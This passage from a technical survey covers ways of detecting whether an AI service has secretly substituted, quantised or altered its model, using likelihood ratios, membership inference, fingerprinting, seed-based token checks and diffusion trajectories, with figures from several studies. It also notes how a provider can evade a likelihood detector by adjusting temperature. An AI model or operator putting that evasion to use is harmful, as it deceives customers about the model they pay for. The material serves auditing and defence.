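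Suppose that for genuine text the ratio averages 0.05 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the tokens vary independently, the total ratio for a 300-token text averages 15 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √300 = 8.7. The average is 1.7 standard deviations above zero, so about 4% of genuine texts fall below zero and look as if they came from the substitute model. The average grows in proportion to length, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of length, so at 900 tokens the average would be three standard deviations above zero.

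A substituted model normally affects every answer, so the operator can add up the ratios of many answers. Ten answers of 300 tokens each give a total of 150 nats, about 5.5 times the standard deviation of 27. Adding ratios doesn't help with a single edited answer, where one changed date may affect only a few terms of the sum.

These figures assume exact likelihoods. Exact replay provides them for some masked models, but ELBO estimates are noisy. If the error in the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 10 nats, the total standard deviation is √(8.7² + 10²) = 13.2 nats. The average is then 1.1 standard deviations above zero, and about 13% of genuine texts fall below zero.

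Using the same masks for both models cancels part of this error, as it did in the training of LLaDA 1.5. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the error in the difference drops from 10 nats to 3.2, and the separation rises to 1.6 standard deviations. Sharing masks doesn't remove the bias of the ELBOs, though.

### ELBO ratios in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning routinely compares successive versions of a diffusion model in this way. Ou and colleagues compare the updated model's ELBO for an answer with that of the older version that generated it. Over their training length of 256 tokens, a difference of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 12.8 nats, a probability ratio of about 360,000. They divide the total by length before exponentiating, which gives a ratio of 1.05.

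A detector should not simply copy that step, because dividing by length hides how strong the evidence is. An average difference of 0.05 is much stronger evidence over 3,000 tokens than over 30. The operator can either keep the total or use a threshold that depends on length.

Ou and colleagues used only two random draws per estimate. They used the same masks for both versions and paired each mask with its complement, so that every token was masked in exactly one mask of each pair. This was accurate enough for training, which averages over many answers, but they didn't test whether it could identify the source of a single answer.

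Their training also limits how far the model moves from a reference model, using an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They tried three estimators. One included the exponential of the ELBO difference and produced rare, extreme spikes. Another, the plain average of the log-ratio, became negative, and training collapsed. The third, half the squared ELBO difference, was stable.

A true Kullback–Leibler divergence can't be negative, so the last result suggests that an ELBO ratio can favour the reference model even on text from the model under test, which could mislead a detector. However, the collapsed run is an extreme case, and the software also reused answers from slightly older versions of the model, which may have contributed to the negative value.

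### Evidence from membership inference

No published study appears to have used ELBO ratios to identify which of two diffusion models wrote a text. The closest measurements come from membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data. For a fine-tuned model, this usually means comparing its predictions with those of the original model.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models*, measured how much this comparison depends on the mask. They scored each scientific paper under 100 random masks, using the same masks for both models. Changing the mask moved the average per-token difference between the models by about 0.10, while training texts and unseen texts differed by only about 0.06. Even with shared masks, a single draw is therefore too noisy to rely on.

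A few tokens with extreme differences also dominated the averages. The SAMA method reduces this effect by voting. It repeatedly picks about ten masked tokens and records only which model predicted them better.

*JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) chooses the masks more carefully. It finds the 64 tokens that the original model predicts with the least confidence, masks them together and runs each model once. It then limits each token's log-ratio to between −0.41 and 0.41 and takes the average. The table gives mean AUROCs over six kinds of text, with 1,000 training and 1,000 unseen documents of each kind.

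| Signal | Network runs | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model's loss | 16 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| JUMP without the original model | 16 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| SAMA, both models | 32 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| JUMP, both models | 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Most of the signal comes from comparing the models. At a false positive rate of 1%, JUMP still identified only 47% of the training documents on LLaDA-8B, and its AUROC fell to 0.73 when the model had seen its training data only twice.

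*Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Shailesh K, 2026) reports a less favourable result for a simple ratio. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, dividing the fine-tuned model's loss by the original's gave AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.70, no better than the fine-tuned model's loss alone. The results may disagree partly because dividing two losses is different from subtracting log-likelihoods. A classifier trained on the loss at four masking levels and other signals from inside the network reached an AUROC of 0.88.

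In the same study, fine-tuning improved the ELBO by 2.19 to 2.75 nats on training texts and by 1.39 to 2.12 nats on unseen texts of the same kind, though Shailesh K doesn't specify whether these are totals or averages per token. The large gain on unseen texts makes it harder to detect whether a text was in the training set, but it would help to distinguish the fine-tuned model from the original, because fine-tuning changed the likelihood of a whole kind of text. All these texts came from existing collections, and the differences could be smaller or larger on text the models generate.

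### Recognising altered copies of a model

A model's owner may suspect that someone else's service runs a modified copy of the model. Without access to that copy, the owner can't compute the ideal ratio. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the service's text with the owner's model and several unrelated open models.

TOPF sends prompts to the suspect service and computes the log-probability of every token in its answers under each of these models. A trained network converts this table into a short list of numbers called the signature. The detection score is high if the suspect's signature is close to that of the owner's model and further from those of the others.

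They tested six autoregressive models against copies altered by fine-tuning, merging with other models, quantisation or prompt changes. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.00 for Qwen2.5-7B. On three reasoning models, perplexity under the owner's model alone had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.97, nearly as high as TOPF's 0.95 to 0.99. But at a false positive rate of 3%, perplexity detected 63% to 72% of the copies, while TOPF detected 89% to 93%.

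An ownership test should count a quantised copy as the same model, but a substitution test should detect the difference, because the customer paid for the full version. Yang and colleagues didn't test diffusion models, but for some of these models, exact replay could supply the token probabilities that TOPF needs.

### Checking tokens with a shared random seed

A customer may not know what the provider has changed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to guess by making the sampler's random choices repeatable. Many language-model servers add a random number to each token's logit and output the token with the highest total. A seed determines these numbers, so anyone with the seed and the model's weights can calculate which token the server should have output.

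For example, "fish" might have a logit of 2.0 and "bread" 1.5, and the random numbers added to them might be 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so an honest server outputs "bread". If the server reports "fish", the detector records a gap of 0.3. Judged by likelihood alone, "fish" would seem more normal than "bread", because the model gives it a higher probability.

Different chips and software produce slightly different logits, so an honest server's token sometimes differs from the verifier's when two totals are almost equal. In the tests, 95% to 100% of tokens from honest servers matched the verifier's, compared with 92% to 93% after 4-bit quantisation. The detector averages the gaps over many tokens. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models tested. The third column gives the AUROC for false positive rates up to 1% only, rescaled so that guessing still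 gives 0.5.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights, few false positives | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.867 | 0.607 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The small temperature change was hard to detect because the honest servers used different chips, which widened the range of normal gaps. When the verifier used the same equipment as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

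Without a shared seed, the simplest test is the average negative log-probability under the intended model. This test needed about five to ten times as many tokens as the seed-based detector to detect changes such as quantisation, and a provider could evade it by adjusting the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, quantisation raised the average from 0.50 to 0.56 nats per token. Lowering the temperature to 0.89 brought it down to 0.46, and the likelihood detector then did little better than guessing, although the seed-based detector still worked. The likelihood detector flagged only unusually high averages, so a two-sided test might have caught this attempt, but a provider could tune the temperature more precisely.

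Karvonen and colleagues also checked five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, so the sampler always takes the top token and no seed is needed. Two services were close to their advertised settings and three differed more. Two of those three used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. The test can therefore detect that a service deviates from the reference, but not whether its model is worse.

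### The order of unmasking as evidence

Karvonen and colleagues tested only autoregressive models, but their plan for speculative decoding suggests how to adapt the method. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large one accepts or replaces them. Under the plan, the server would record how each token was produced so that the verifier could apply the right rule.

A masked diffusion model would need a similar record of the pass on which it filled each position. The verifier could then recreate the input to any pass by taking the finished text and masking every position filled on that pass or later. After running the denoiser on that input, it could check both the word chosen and the position filled. In the earlier example, the first pass gives "fish" a probability of 0.85 and "sells" 0.60. If the server's stated rule is to fill the blanks with the highest probabilities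 first, filling "sells" before "fish" breaks that rule, even if the final sentence is the same. The difference of 0.25 is probably far too large for the chip to have caused.

This check would run the network once per pass instead of once for the whole text, although the verifier could do the runs in parallel or check a random sample. Each pass and position would also need its own repeatable random numbers. For models that can revise finished tokens, such as DiffusionGemma, the final text doesn't determine the earlier states, so the server would have to save those states too.

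*Every Step Counts* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the denoising trajectory contains information about which model produced it. For each pass, the method records in a table which positions the model fills and whether its confidence in earlier tokens rises or falls. It fits a Gaussian to every cell of the table for each candidate model, then picks the model under which a new output's trajectory, rather than its text, has the highest likelihood.

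The next table gives AUROCs for answers of 32 tokens to arithmetic and programming tasks. Perplexity here comes from the probabilities recorded during generation.

| Models to tell apart | Arithmetic, perplexity | Arithmetic, trajectory | Programming, perplexity | Programming, trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA and Dream | 0.695 | 0.9995 | 0.697 | 0.989 |
| Two training runs from the same starting model | 0.516 | 0.818 | 0.417 | 0.651 |
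| Two stages of one training run | 0.493 | 0.669 | 0.409 | 0.626 |

The trajectory separates LLaDA from Dream almost perfectly, but closely related models are still hard to tell apart. For the two training runs, the method detected 38% of cases on arithmetic and 14% on programming at a 5% false positive rate. The perplexity results don't show that a likelihood ratio would fail, because Li and colleagues didn't compare the likelihood of the same text under both models.

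The method also depends on the server's record of the generation. A version that uses only the tokens present at each pass, without the confidences, was less accurate but still useful. An auditor can check the record by rerunning the denoiser if the model is open, but a customer of a closed model such as Mercury has to trust the record the company supplies.
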